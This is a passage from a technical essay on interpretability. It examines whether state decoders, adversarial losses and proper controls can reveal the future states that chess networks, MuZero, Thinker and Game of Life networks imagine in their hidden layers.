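| Cells 2 and 4, averaged | (0, 0.5, 0, 0.5) | Half an agent in each of two cells |
| Cell 3 at strength 0.3, added to the current cell | (1, 0, 0.3, 0) | Agent in cell 1, with a faint trace in cell 3 |

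The top row is the case that the method needs. In the row below it, a layer has swapped two entries. This loses no information, since later layers could swap them back, but the decoder confidently shows the wrong cell. The reading is as clean as the correct one, so its quality gives no warning. It also happens to match the agent's real position, and a researcher would probably conclude that the network had not yet begun to look ahead. (A rotation between layers misleads the logit lens in the same way.)

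Writing a state into the network would expose this mistake. Suppose that the later layers move the agent towards whichever cell the hidden state represents. If the researcher writes in $e_3$, a network that uses the encoder's format will move the agent to the right. In the network with the swap, $e_3$ represents cell 1, so the agent will stay where it is.

#### Several candidates at once

A network that compares options may have to hold several of them at once. If it averages their encodings, the decoder shows half an agent in cell 2 and half in cell 4, which is not a valid state of the corridor. The result would be more misleading if the encoder represented each cell by its number, because the average of 2 and 4 is 3, and the decoder would show the agent in a cell the network was not considering. In chess, candidate positions that are only a move or two apart agree on most squares, so their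 average would look like the current board with a few faint pieces.

There is a mathematical example of a network that searches in this way. Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, consider a task in which a model has to decide which of two nodes in a graph can be reached from a starting node. They prove that a transformer with two layers can solve it by feeding its output vector back in as its next input, as in Coconut. After $c$ of these steps, the vector is

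$$h = \frac{1}{\sqrt{|V_c|}} \sum_{v \in V_c} E(v),$$

where $V_c$ is the set of nodes reachable within $c$ moves, $|V_c|$ is how many there are, and $E(v)$ is the encoder's vector for node $v$. In the corridor, an agent that starts in cell 1 and moves one cell at a time can reach cells 1, 2 and 3 within two moves. The vector would be about (0.58, 0.58, 0.58, 0).

Although every part of this vector is in the encoder's format, a decoder designed for a single state would not give a sensible answer. Measuring how closely the vector aligns with each encoding separately works better. Zhu and colleagues did this with a two-layer model they had trained. The vector aligned much more closely with reachable nodes than with the others, more closely still with nodes that had only just become reachable, and most closely with those on the best path. There are too many possible chess positions to compare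 a hidden state with all of them, but a researcher could compare it with the positions after each legal move, after subtracting the part they share with the current board.

Networks may rarely search like this without special training. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found signs of it only in small models that they trained from scratch to reason with such vectors. In one of these, a two-layer model, removing the unwritten steps reduced accuracy from 94.5% to 13.8%. When they gave averaged token vectors to QwQ-32B, an ordinary reasoning model, it processed them almost exactly like the single most likely token. This second result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the averages came from the model's own predictions and were typically about as lopsided as a 96-to-4 split, so they contained little mixture to begin with.

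Backour (2026), in *The Dynamics of Continuous Mixture Collapse in Language Models*, used more even mixtures. One vector was half "blood", a quarter "grass" and a quarter "sky", and Backour asked the model what colour the thing was. A model that preserved the mixture would answer red 50% of the time and green and blue 25% each. Over six such triples and ten wordings of the question, the prediction was 99.5% red. Backour also measured how well the final layer preserved a mixture's proportions, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is a complete switch to the larger part. The smallest Qwen3.5 model scored 0.63 and the largest 0.13, while untrained copies scored 0.82 and 0.61. Training therefore seems to make language models pick one option, especially larger ones.

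An averaged encoding may be less of a problem in practice than the corridor example suggests, at least in language models, which tend not to keep one for long. But the encoder only has to represent one state at a time, so its format has no place for a second. A network that does hold several candidates at once must therefore separate them in some other way, for instance by storing them in different parts of the hidden state.

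#### A candidate behind the current state

In the last row of the table, the candidate is in exactly the right format but is weaker than the current state. If the decoder rounds its numbers to 0 or 1, cell 3 disappears. Residual connections make a weaker candidate quite likely because, although they help to preserve the encoder's format, they also carry the current state into every later layer unless a layer removes it. Subtracting $e_1$ would reveal the candidate in the corridor, but in a real network the researcher does not know how much of the current state is left, and an error in the subtraction could itself look like a candidate.

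#### Plans without future states

A network may also store only what changes. In the corridor, "two cells to the right" is enough to identify cell 3 if the current cell is also available. In chess, an ordinary move changes two squares, so a network that keeps the current board and a short list of moves has all the information about the future board without representing that board. The Sokoban agent that Bush and colleagues studied does something like this. Its plan consists of information about future movements of the boxes and the agent, attached to each square of the current board.

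A plan could also be more abstract, such as attacking the king. Wichers and colleagues came to suspect that their chess network planned this way. Even a network that does imagine future states might keep only the parts that matter for its decision. In MountainCar, de Vries and colleagues found that MuZero's encoder strongly distorted the true layout of the states, grouping those with similar values and pulling apart neighbours whose values differed. Reconstructing a picture requires details that don't affect value, which the network doesn't need for choosing an action.

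### How far the comparison with the logit lens holds

The success of the logit lens is the main precedent for decoding hidden states in this way. Both methods apply a component meant for one end of the network to its middle layers, but they differ in several ways, most of which make the state decoder's task harder.

A language model's later layers must produce the format that its output head reads, whatever format the middle layers use. The logit lens applies that head to the middle layers, so it tests for a format that the model needs. A chess network, however, never uses the state decoder, and no layer after the first needs the encoder's output format. The chess counterpart of the logit lens is therefore to apply the policy head to the middle layers, as Sandmann and colleagues did with Leela.

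The Game of Life network is an exception because its answer, like its input, is a grid. Wichers and colleagues train one decoder both to produce this answer and to rebuild the first grid from the encoder's output. Applying that decoder to the intermediate steps is very close to using a logit lens, so success there is weaker evidence about networks whose inputs and outputs are different kinds of thing.

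The logit lens is used to find the output that later layers will produce, whereas a state decoder is used to find states that the network may never output, including ones it evaluates and rejects. The logit lens can miss information that the model stores for later use, as it did with the word "plasma" in GPT-2, and a rejected chess position might be at least as hard to find.

GPT-2 uses one matrix for both input and output, which makes the encoder's format hard to distinguish from the output's. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues rely on this shared matrix when they apply the lens to their GPT-2 models, where it measures how similar a hidden state is to each token's input vector. But because the matrix is shared, experiments on GPT-2 cannot show which of the two formats its middle layers have kept. In models with a separate output matrix, a good reading from the lens is evidence for the output's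 format, not the encoder's. In a chess network, no single matrix could serve for both, because the input is a board and the output is a move.

The most serious difference is that the logit lens can be checked against the model's final output, while candidate states have no comparable reference. Wichers and colleagues chose the Game of Life because they could calculate the intermediate grids, and they acknowledge that for more interesting problems nobody can know in advance what a network represents.

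Researchers could instead check whether a decoded chess position is legal and follows from the current one. But a decoder can pass this check by accident, which weakens the evidence. A typical position has around thirty legal moves, and a decoder that reproduces the current board with one piece misplaced will sometimes show the result of one of them. Its success rate would have to be well above a baseline, such as that of the same decoder on a network with random weights. Writing a chosen state $s'$ into the hidden layers avoids this problem, because the researcher can work out beforehand how the output should change.

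## Training hidden states and decoders to fit each other

A state decoder trained only on the encoder's output will incorrectly decode imagined states that are in any other format. Wichers and colleagues reduce this risk with two extra training losses. The autoencoder loss changes the network itself so that its encoder and decoder use the same format. The adversarial loss changes only the state decoder, so that its outputs look like real states.

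### What each loss changes

The Game of Life network encodes the first grid as $h_0 = E(s_1)$, its recurrent layer $F$ computes $h_1$ to $h_n$, and $D$ turns $h_n$ into a guess at the final grid. The task loss, $L_{\text{task}}$, measures the error of that guess. The autoencoder loss skips $F$ and compares the first grid with what the decoder makes of its encoding:

$$L_{\text{auto}} = \lVert D(E(s_1)) - s_1 \rVert^2.$$

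If four cells are (1, 0, 1, 0) and the decoder returns (0.9, 0.2, 0.7, 0), the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.14. Training minimizes the average of the two losses, $\tfrac{1}{2}(L_{\text{task}} + L_{\text{auto}})$.

$F$ does not appear in $L_{\text{auto}}$, so this loss only affects the middle steps indirectly. Without it, the decoder learns from $h_n$ alone, and the encoder can use any format that $F$ can read. With it, the same decoder has to read both $h_0$ and $h_n$, which is easiest if they share a format. Wichers and colleagues hope that the steps in between will then keep to that format too, but nothing in the training checks them. A decoder with enough layers could also learn to read two formats, which would defeat the purpose. (In their experiments, an encoder and decoder of one layer each did give more readable hidden states than ones with three.)

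The autoencoder loss changes a network to make its hidden states easier to decode, so successful decoding is evidence about networks trained with this loss. A network trained without it might store its states differently. If researchers start with a trained network and keep its weights fixed, the loss can only train the decoder.

The adversarial loss suits a finished network. Wichers and colleagues freeze the encoder and $F$ and add a discriminator $C$, a second network that receives a grid and estimates the probability that it is a real state. They describe the training in words. In the standard form of such losses, with averages over many examples, the discriminator minimizes

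$$L_{\text{disc}} = -\,\text{mean} \log C(s) \;-\; \text{mean} \log\big(1 - C(D(h_t))\big),$$

which is low when it gives real grids a high probability and decoded ones a low probability. At the same time, the decoder minimizes

$$L_{\text{task}} + L_{\text{auto}} + \lambda L_{\text{adv}}, \qquad L_{\text{adv}} = -\,\text{mean} \log C(D(h_t)),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the new term.

| Loss | What lowers it | Weights it changes |
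|---|---|---|
| Task | A correct final grid | Encoder, recurrent layer and decoder; later only the decoder |
| Autoencoder | Rebuilding the first grid | Encoder and decoder; later only the decoder |
| Discriminator | Telling real grids from decoded ones | Discriminator |
| Adversarial | Decoded grids that the discriminator rates as real | Decoder |

### What the adversarial loss cannot do

The adversarial loss can repair small mismatches. Suppose a network considers cell 3 of the four-cell corridor, and its hidden state is (0.1, 0, 0.7, 0), a slightly distorted version of the encoder's format. No real state looks like this, so the decoder learns to output the correct state, (0, 0, 1, 0).

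The same training also makes decoded states look normal when they shouldn't. If the network averages a state with the agent in cell 2 and one with the agent in cell 4, a plain decoder shows half an agent in each cell, so the researcher can see that something is unusual. After adversarial training, the decoder will tend to show one whole agent, and tiny numerical differences may determine which cell it appears in. In chess, the problem could be even harder to notice. If White has one knight left and the network averages two positions with the knight on different squares, the decoder could draw a knight on both, which would look normal because White starts the game with two.

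The adversarial loss allows this because it never compares a decoded state with the hidden state it came from. The discriminator scores each decoded state separately, so shuffling the decoded states among the hidden states would not change the average score. Suppose real agents are in each of four cells equally often. If the decoder also shows each cell a quarter of the time, the best possible discriminator outputs ½ for every decoded state. The adversarial loss is then log 2, or about 0.69, whether the decoder shows the correct cell or always shows the next one along.

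Wichers and colleagues acknowledge that the method trains the decoder to output an intermediate state that looks real, not necessarily one that is correct. The other two losses reward correct states, but only at $h_0$ and $h_n$. If a middle hidden state is very different from both, these losses do little to constrain what the decoder outputs for it. Even if that hidden state were pure noise, the decoder could still produce a clean picture, since the generator in an ordinary generative adversarial network starts from random numbers.

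How much this matters depends on the environment. Any grid of live and dead cells is a possible Game of Life state, so the discriminator can reject little besides cells that are neither alive nor dead and patterns that rarely occur. Chess positions are much more predictable. Each side has one king, and pawns never stand on the first or last rank. A decoder can therefore learn a lot about what to draw without any information from the network's middle layers.

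A discriminator that helped to train a decoder also can't serve as an independent test of it. Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026) point out in *Phantom Evidence* that, for the best discriminator, the odds that a picture is real equal its frequency among real pictures divided by its frequency among generated ones. As the generator improves, this ratio approaches 1 for every picture.

### Convincing pictures from scrambled brain scans

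Neuroscientists have run into this problem when reconstructing what people see from brain scans. In *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024) examined two reconstruction methods. In both, a translator turns the scan of someone looking at a photograph into numerical features of the image and its caption. A diffusion model trained on many pictures then turns these features into an image. Like a decoder with adversarial training, the diffusion model can produce a realistic image from very poor input.

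In one method, researchers generated five images for each scan and kept the one most similar to the photograph being viewed. Shirakawa and colleagues repeated this with scrambled scans. For each voxel (a small volume of brain tissue), they independently shuffled the measurements among the photographs. The scrambled scans contained no information about which photograph the person had seen, but keeping the best of five still gave convincing images. The published images are selected examples, so they don't establish how often this happens.

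The translator also seemed to do little more than sort photographs into familiar groups. The photographs in the dataset fell into about 40 clusters, such as giraffes and tennis, and the test photographs closely resembled ones from training. When the researchers left a cluster out of training, the translator often failed to place any of its photographs correctly. On another dataset, where the training and test categories differed, the methods produced realistic pictures even when the person had been looking at a simple geometric shape.

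A chess decoder could make a similar mistake. If it learns from sensible games, it may redraw strange positions as ordinary ones. The lines a player considers and rejects often contain blunders, so the decoder might be most likely to redraw the positions that interest researchers most.

Kamitani and Shirakawa, who both worked on the brain study, measure how strongly a convincing picture supports the claim that a reconstruction is genuine. They divide the probability of getting such a picture from a genuine reconstruction by the probability of getting one from a spurious reconstruction. In one hypothetical example, 95% of genuine and 90% of spurious reconstructions look realistic, so the ratio is about 1.06 and realism is almost worthless as evidence. In another, the test is to pick the true image out of 100 candidates. Genuine reconstructions pass 90% of the time and spurious ones 1%, so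 the ratio is 90.

Checking many layers also weakens the evidence. Suppose a chess decoder produces a legal next position by chance 5% of the time. If the layers were independent, a researcher who checked the 14 middle layers of Leela's network would find at least one such position for $1 - 0.95^{14}$, or 51%, of boards. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real figure would probably be lower. To guard against this problem, the researcher can choose the layer in advance or apply the same selection to the controls.

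### Controls for a state decoder

A decoder's successes mean little until researchers know how often it succeeds with nothing to find. One cheap control is to give it a hidden state from a different input. Zhang, Liang and Zhou (2026), in *Seeing Without Seeing*, recommend this for reconstructing pictures that people imagine. Their problem is close to that of decoding candidate states, because nobody can observe the imagined picture and researchers have to score the result against a substitute, such as a photograph that the person memorised. They propose to rerun the whole procedure with another trial's brain activity, changing nothing else, and to report the fall in the average score:

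$$\Lambda = \text{mean score}\big(D(h), \text{target}\big) - \text{mean score}\big(D(h_{\text{other}}), \text{target}\big).$$

If $\Lambda$ is close to zero, the score depends little on the particular brain activity. Zhang and colleagues stress that nobody has validated the measure yet. They also looked for controls of this kind in ten published studies, and found one that reported a control readers could fully check and five that reported controls readers could partly check.

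Swapping hidden states between chess games would be too easy a test. Each hidden state still contains much of its own board, so a decoder that only copied the current position would pass. Zhang and colleagues describe the same problem with pictures. If there are ten equally common categories, a decoder that recovers the category perfectly but nothing else will pick the true picture over a random one 95% of the time. They therefore recommend swaps within a category as well.

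In chess, a stricter control would keep the current board and swap only what the layers have added to it. For a network with residual connections, a researcher could decode

$$E(s) + \big(\tilde{h}_\ell - E(\tilde{s})\big),$$

where $\tilde{s}$ is a different position and $\tilde{h}_\ell$ its hidden state at the same layer. If this gives legal next positions as often as the real $h_\ell$ does, they are probably the work of the decoder and the copied board. The opposite result would be less conclusive, because the network never produces such mixtures and the decoder might fail on them for that reason alone.

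An untrained network provides another baseline. Its random layers have learned nothing about chess, but the residual connections still carry the current board through them. The researcher trains a new decoder for this network with the same losses. If this decoder still outputs future positions, they come from the current board and what the decoder learned in training about how positions look.

The decoder might also do part of the calculation. In the Game of Life network, the task loss trains the decoder to produce the fourth grid from the last hidden state. A decoder with several layers could learn to compute the fourth grid from the third. It would then show the third grid when applied to a hidden state that contains the second, and the researcher would credit the network with the decoder's step. Researchers can test for this by training a decoder of the same size on the encoder's output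 alone and checking whether it can produce the next grid. If it can, the original decoder is powerful enough to compute a step, so its pictures don't show which grid the network had reached.

Controls are also useful when decoding fails. Shirakawa and colleagues gave the diffusion models the true features of a photograph, to simulate a perfect translation from the brain. The models produced pictures that were similar in meaning to the original but did not look like it. A simpler method, which adjusts an image until its features match, produced close copies. The equivalent test for a state decoder is to encode unusual positions, including blunders, and check that $D(E(s'))$ returns them. If it doesn't, the decoder would miss such positions in the hidden layers even if the network stored them in exactly the encoder's format. None of the ten studies that Zhang and colleagues checked reported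 a test like this.

Supervised probes avoid the main weakness of the adversarial loss. A probe $P$ minimizes a loss such as $\lVert P(h_\ell) - y \rVert^2$, where $y$ is the known label. Shuffling the labels would increase this loss, so the probe has to use information in each hidden state that correlates with its label. Later researchers used probes to read plans from Sokoban agents. But a probe will not discover a line of play that only the network considered. An unsupervised state decoder might, although the researcher would have no label to confirm it.

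### Decoding the imagined states of MuZero

Researchers can label MuZero's imagined states because its design fixes what each one represents. For example, the vector that the dynamics function returns after three actions should represent the situation after those actions. If the agent took those actions in the game, the game record contains the true observation, which can serve as the label.

Let $o_t$ be the observation at time $t$, and let $z_{t+k}^{(k)}$ be the hidden state that MuZero reaches by encoding $o_t$ and imagining the next $k$ actions of the game. Guei and colleagues describe two penalties that developers can add to MuZero's usual training loss:

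$$L_{\text{rec}} = \sum_{k=0}^{K} \ell\big(o_{t+k},\, D(z_{t+k}^{(k)})\big), \qquad L_{\text{con}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} d\big(E(o_{t+k}),\, z_{t+k}^{(k)}\big).$$

Here $\ell$ measures the difference between two observations and $d$ the difference between two hidden states. The reconstruction loss, $L_{\text{rec}}$, trains the encoder, the dynamics function and the decoder together so that the decoder recovers the true observation from an imagined state. The consistency loss, $L_{\text{con}}$, involves no decoder. It trains imagined states to match the encoder's output for the real observation, in effect making the same-format hypothesis a training target. The simplest version of $d$ is the squared difference, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives for EfficientZero, a successor to MuZero. Guei and colleagues use SimSiam, a method from computer vision.

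They trained on five imagined steps, then decoded much longer sequences.

| Imagined steps | Go and Gomoku | Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Accurate in Go; some blurry, wrong stones in Gomoku | Outlines mostly right; ball missing in Breakout, ghosts blurry in Ms. Pacman |
| 5 | Still close to the real board | More errors in small moving objects, but the sequence follows the real game |
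| 20 | Blurry stones | More errors still |
| Whole game so far | Several mistakes, but the sequence follows the real game | The sequence departs from the real game |

In the top row, the ball in Breakout is already missing from the decoder's output before MuZero has simulated any steps, so its absence five steps later does not show that the dynamics function failed to preserve information about it. Decoding was also less accurate for positions from the beginning of training, which no longer came up in the finished network's own games.

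The two penalties mattered much more for the video games than for the board games. Guei and colleagues had to give the reconstruction loss a weight of 25 in Breakout, because frames decoded with weights of 15 or less were mostly wrong. Adding the consistency loss made the frames much clearer. In Go, a reconstruction weight of 1 was enough, and the consistency loss made almost no difference, so they left it out for both board games. The decoded boards in the table therefore come from networks that were not directly trained to keep imagined states in the encoder's format.

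Neither penalty had a clear effect on playing strength. Guei and colleagues tried eight combinations of weights for the two penalties in Go, and the ratings ranged from 919 to 1131 with no trend. The version without a decoder was rated 1000. The 89-point advantage of their main version is well within this range, so reconstruction probably did not cause it.

They also decoded a search tree in Gomoku, where a player wins by getting five stones in a row. MuZero's search can include impossible moves, such as placing a stone on an occupied point or playing on after someone has won. The decoded boards were accurate for legal positions and blurry for impossible ones. The blur is useful because it suggests that the position is unfamiliar to the network. An adversarial loss would have penalized the blur, so the decoder might have drawn a sharp, ordinary board instead.

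MuZero can choose good moves even when its decoded boards are blurry. The search averages many value estimates, and in Go some of their errors cancelled out. In Gomoku, the values stayed accurate for about ten imagined steps after the game had ended, although the boards decoded from those steps were blurry. More search improved play in both board games, but in Breakout and Ms. Pacman, performance fell once the search reached thousands of simulations, possibly because errors built up.

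An agent's model may be least accurate for the options that the agent rejects. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) tested this in *What model does MuZero learn?*, using rewards instead of decoded pictures. They trained 80 agents on three tasks (balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and playing Breakout) and compared the total reward that MuZero predicted for a sequence of actions with the true total. The error was close to zero for short sequences but grew steadily with length, up to the 10 steps used in training (5 in Breakout), even for actions chosen by the agent's own policy. It was larger for sequences that the agent was unlikely to choose. When the researchers removed the learned preferences that guide the search towards likely moves, planning with MuZero's model failed completely in the spacecraft task and Breakout. They warn that their conclusions may not apply to versions of MuZero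 trained with extra losses, such as reconstruction.

A decoded picture of a rejected option may be wrong because the decoder decoded the hidden state incorrectly or because MuZero predicted the wrong outcome. Someone who wants to know why an agent made a decision needs an accurate picture of its prediction, even if the prediction was mistaken. But a decoder trained on the game record, which shows only what really happened, gets a better score for correcting MuZero's mistakes than for showing them.

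#### A planner that imagines in pictures

*Thinker* (Chung, Anokhin and Krueger, 2023) avoids the need for a separate decoder by training the planner's model to predict future frames. Before each real move in Sokoban, the agent takes 19 imaginary steps in this model. It chooses which actions to try and when to return to the start, but must return after five steps in a row. In one published example, the agent tried four plans that pushed different boxes towards the targets. It then followed the third for its next five moves, probably because that plan had a high predicted return. A person can view the predicted frames of all four plans, including the three the agent rejected.

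The loss for a predicted frame $\hat{s}$ can be the squared error on every pixel, but the main version of Thinker uses

$$L_{\text{state}} = \lVert g(\hat{s}) - g(s) \rVert^2,$$

where $g$ is the encoder of the part of the model that predicts values and actions. This makes training concentrate on details that matter for choosing actions. In principle, a frame could then look wrong while having the right features. In practice, the frames were of high quality, which Chung and colleagues attribute to $g$ being a convolutional network, a type that preserves local detail.

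After 50 million frames of training, the agent solved 94.5% of Sokoban levels, compared with 56.7% for the same learning algorithm without the model. Removing the loss on predicted states made the results clearly worse. In MuZero, reconstruction has made little difference to performance, so whether readable imagined states help an agent seems to depend on the agent's design.

Even here, the predicted frames may not show what the decision was based on. The agent receives a summary of the predicted returns and the model's hidden state, not the frames. Chung and colleagues designed the model so that when it predicts frames badly, its value estimates can be based on the starting position and the list of actions instead. The agent also has its own memory, where it could do further planning that the frames wouldn't show.

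These methods do not transfer easily to a network like Leela's, because nobody has labels for any future positions in its hidden states. A developer could train layer 8 to decode into the position after the next move, but finding that position there would not show whether the network would have looked ahead without the training, because the training would have put it there.

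## The Game of Life experiments

Wichers and colleagues tested their decoder on the Game of Life because its true intermediate grids are known. The decoder worked very well on small networks whose design and training favoured readable hidden states, and much less well on the other networks.

### The rules and a network that follows them

The mathematician John Conway devised the game in 1970. It has no players. Every cell of a grid is alive or dead, and the number of live cells among its eight neighbours determines what happens to it in the next generation:

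- A live cell with two or three live neighbours stays alive.
- A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive.
- Every other cell is dead.

All cells update at the same time. For example, a horizontal row of three live cells becomes a vertical row of three. The two end cells each have only one live neighbour, so they die, while the dead cells directly above and below the middle cell each have three, so they come alive.

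The first grid determines all the later ones, so a researcher can compare a decoded grid with the true one cell by cell. The game also favors computing the generations in order. McCrum and Kee (2024), in *Conway's Game of Life as an Analogue to a Habitable World*, explain that the game can run any computer program, so there is no general shortcut to a distant generation. This argument does not rule out shortcuts over a few generations. A cell's state after three generations depends only on the 7-by-7 block around it, so a network could in principle learn to predict it directly from those 49 cells. But the cells can form about 560 trillion patterns, so applying the one-generation rule three times is much simpler.

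Springer and Kenyon (2020), in *It's Hard For Neural Networks to Learn the Game of Life*, give weights for a tiny network that applies the rule perfectly. It has two filters, small sets of weights that it applies to the 3-by-3 block around every cell. The first filter adds up the eight neighbours and a tenth of the centre cell, then subtracts 3. The second adds up all nine cells and subtracts 2. The network replaces negative results with zero to get *a* from the first filter and *b* from the second, then calculates *b* − 10*a*.

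| Cell now | Live neighbours | *a* | *b* | *b* − 10*a* | Next generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Dead |
| Dead | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Alive |
| Dead | 4 | 1 | 2 | −8 | Dead |
| Live | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Dead |
| Live | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Alive |
| Live | 3 | 0.1 | 2 | 1 | Alive |
| Live | 4 | 1.1 | 3 | −8 | Dead |

After the network replaces the negative numbers with zero again, it has a new grid of ones and zeros, which the same weights can turn into the next grid. Three passes produce the fourth grid, and the second and third grids appear along the way in the same format as the input. If a network learned a solution like this, its hidden states would be easy to decode.

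### Decoding and scoring the grids in between

The encoder, recurrent layer and decoder in these networks are all convolutional, so they apply the same filters everywhere on the grid. The researchers generated a first grid at random, calculated a later one with the game's rules, and trained the network to predict the later grid from the first. In most runs, they also used the autoencoder loss. Training did not use the grids in between. After training, the researchers applied the decoder to the hidden states between the encoder's output and the last step, and rounded every cell to 0 or 1.

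They count a decoded grid as a match if it agrees with a true intermediate grid in at least 95% of cells. It earns one point if it is the first to match that true grid, and half a point if an earlier hidden state has already matched the same one. The score is

$$\frac{\text{points}}{\min(\text{number of decoded hidden states},\ \text{number of true intermediate grids})}.$$

Suppose a network takes three steps to predict three generations ahead. This leaves two hidden states to decode and two true grids to find, the second and the third. In one of the paper's examples, both hidden states decode to the same true grid. This earns 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 points, and dividing by 2 gives a score of 0.75. If only one hidden state had matched a true grid, the score would be 0.5.

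The order of the matches does not affect the score. Wichers and colleagues allow this because it is unclear which hidden state should match which grid when a network takes more or fewer steps than there are generations. But this makes the scoring lenient when there are as many steps as generations. A network that showed the third grid before the second would get a perfect score, and one that never showed the third grid could still get 0.75.

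The 95% threshold is also fairly lenient. On the 32-by-32 grids that Springer and Kenyon used, 51 of the 1,024 cells could be wrong. If 27% of the cells are alive, that is about one error for every five or six live cells. A network that computed its next step from such a grid would be unlikely to predict the final one accurately, because each wrong cell can affect nine cells a generation later. So when a network's answer is almost perfect but its decoded intermediate grids have errors, the hidden states probably contain more accurate grids than the decoder recovers.

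### Results with equal numbers of steps

The researchers averaged each network's score over ten thousand starting grids, then averaged the results across networks with the same design. In this table, the number of steps is both how many generations ahead the network had to predict and how many times it applied its recurrent layer.

| Steps | Autoencoder loss | Same weights at every step | Runs | Mean score |
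|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Yes | Yes | 6 | 1.00 |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | 42 | 0.99 |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | 33 | 0.93 |
| 3 | No | Yes | 22 | 0.56 |
| 3 | Yes | No | 20 | 0.40 |

With the autoencoder loss and shared weights, the decoder recovered nearly all the intermediate grids. This is good evidence that a network can store states it computes itself in a format its decoder can read. The score fell only slightly with a fourth step, but nobody has reported whether it keeps falling over longer sequences.

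Removing either the autoencoder loss or the shared weights made the hidden states much harder to read. Without the autoencoder loss, the decoder mainly learns to read the last hidden state, so the 0.56 measures how often the middle steps share a format with the end of the network rather than with the encoder. The 0.40 for separate weights fits the argument that a network is more likely to keep one format when it uses the same layer at every step.

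A typical chess network has neither feature. Wichers and colleagues report no Game of Life networks that lack both, so their results do not show how much would remain readable in such a network. However, the paper does not mention residual connections in its networks. Many chess networks have them, and they might keep the hidden states more readable than we would expect from the 0.40.

Smaller components gave better scores. Networks whose layers produced 20 channels (grids of numbers) scored 0.09 higher than networks with more channels. One-layer encoders and decoders scored 0.14 higher than three-layer ones. This second difference is reassuring because a one-layer decoder is less able to compute part of the next generation itself.

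#### Which networks and decoders the averages include

The averages leave out every network that did not reach 99% accuracy on the final grid during training, which is reasonable because a network that has not learned the rules has no correct intermediate grids to find. But training on this task often fails, and Wichers and colleagues do not say how many networks they excluded. Springer and Kenyon trained 64 networks of the smallest possible size to predict one generation, and only 3 learned it. None that small learned to predict two or more. With three or more generations, fewer than half the networks succeeded even when they had 24 times as many filters as necessary, and some failed networks simply predicted that every cell would be dead.

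Sharing weights between steps does not seem to remove the difficulty. *Data-Centric Approach to Constrained Machine Learning* (2024) compares minimal networks that reuse the same 23 weights with networks that have a separate set for each generation, and neither type learned to predict three generations ahead. Much of the problem may come from the standard practice of setting negative numbers to zero. In *It's Much Easier for Neural Networks to Learn Game of Life Dynamics*, Ahmed and Davis (2026) replaced this with a trainable quadratic function, and a network with 34 trainable numbers then learned the one-generation rule in all 128 runs. It would be useful to know whether networks that learn the rule this easily also have more readable hidden states when they predict several generations.

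The averages also use only the better of two decoders for each network, one trained adversarially and one not. The researchers could pick the better decoder because they knew the true grids, which they would not have in chess.

### Fewer or more steps than generations

In other runs, the network took a different number of steps from the number of generations. With the autoencoder loss and shared weights, the results were clearly worse:

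| Generations | Network steps | Runs | Mean score | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 16 | 0.73 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 22 | 0.74 | 1 |

The two scores are nearly equal but mean different things. A network with two steps has only one hidden state to decode, so 0.74 means this state matched one of the two intermediate grids 74% of the time. A network with three steps and two generations has two hidden states and only one true grid to match. It could wait for a step before or after computing the second grid. Either way, the sequence scores at least 1 point if the decoder finds a match, so an average of 0.73 means it found none in at least 27% of sequences.

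These networks may have divided the work in ways that do not correspond to whole generations, or they may have stored whole generations in a format that the decoder could not read. The scores are consistent with both explanations. Later work on looped transformers, which apply the same layers repeatedly, suggests that networks adjust how much they compute per step. *Inside the Loop* (2026) studies models that must follow a chain of links from item to item. Most followed about one link per pass through the layers when they had enough passes, and several per pass when they didn't. Linear probes could read the intermediate items. Replacing parts of the hidden states with parts from other inputs affected the output in ways that showed the models used this information.

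Other looped transformers reach the right answer without such a clear sequence of steps. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) reports that the correct intermediate states were decodable throughout the computation on easier tasks and on tasks without shortcuts. On harder tasks, and on tasks the model could compress, they often became decodable only near the end, even when the final answer was correct. A few generations of the Game of Life are probably closer to the tasks without shortcuts, so finding clear intermediate states there gives little reason to expect equally clear ones in a chess network.

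### What adversarial training added

Wichers and colleagues also compared the two decoders on some of their networks:

| Generations | Network steps | Autoencoder loss | Same weights at every step | Runs | Without adversarial training | With adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | Yes | Yes | 16 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 2 | Yes | Yes | 22 | 0.15 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 3 | Yes | No | 20 | 0.11 | 0.40 |
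| 3 | 3 | No | Yes | 10 | 0.44 | 0.43 |

Adversarial training changes only the decoder, so the improvement from 0.15 to 0.71 means that the hidden states already contained information about the intermediate grids that the plain decoder could not extract. The improvement is somewhat surprising because the loss does not reward correct grids.

A possible explanation is that the plain decoder was making simple, systematic mistakes. Suppose a network stores an intermediate grid with live and dead cells reversed. The plain decoder would show a grid with 73% of cells alive, which is far too many for the generation after a random grid. A discriminator would easily classify it as fake, and the decoder could correct this by reversing the cells. The corrected grid would then match the true one, even though training never compared the two. A decoder could also make mistakes if the values in a middle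 hidden state are smaller than those in the last one, so that live cells fall just below the rounding threshold. In their post on a related experiment, Wichers and colleagues report that cells decoded without adversarial training came out between alive and dead.

The discriminator brought no improvement without the autoencoder loss, although this comparison rests on only ten runs. It may help mainly when the decoder is already close to the right format.

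Judging by the same comparison, keeping the better decoder for each network probably added less than 0.1 to most averages. With three steps and two generations, the adversarial decoder averaged 0.65 and the better of the two averaged 0.73. With two steps and three generations, the figures were 0.71 and 0.74. With separate weights, both were 0.40. The paper does not give separate figures for its best networks, so the 0.99 may depend partly on adversarial training.

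### The order in which networks learn the grids

If a network predicts the final grid by way of the earlier ones, it should learn the earlier ones first. Wichers and colleagues tested this by decoding 15 three-step networks during training and recording when each decoded grid reached 98% agreement with the true one. On average, the second grid reached this level 5,533 training steps before the fourth, and the third reached it 2,773 training steps before the fourth.

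This is some of the most interesting evidence in the paper because training rewarded only the fourth grid (and perhaps the rebuilding of the first). A network that computed the fourth grid directly would not need to develop a readable second grid, let alone develop it earlier. Wichers and colleagues think the networks learn the intermediate grids first because they need them to predict the final one.

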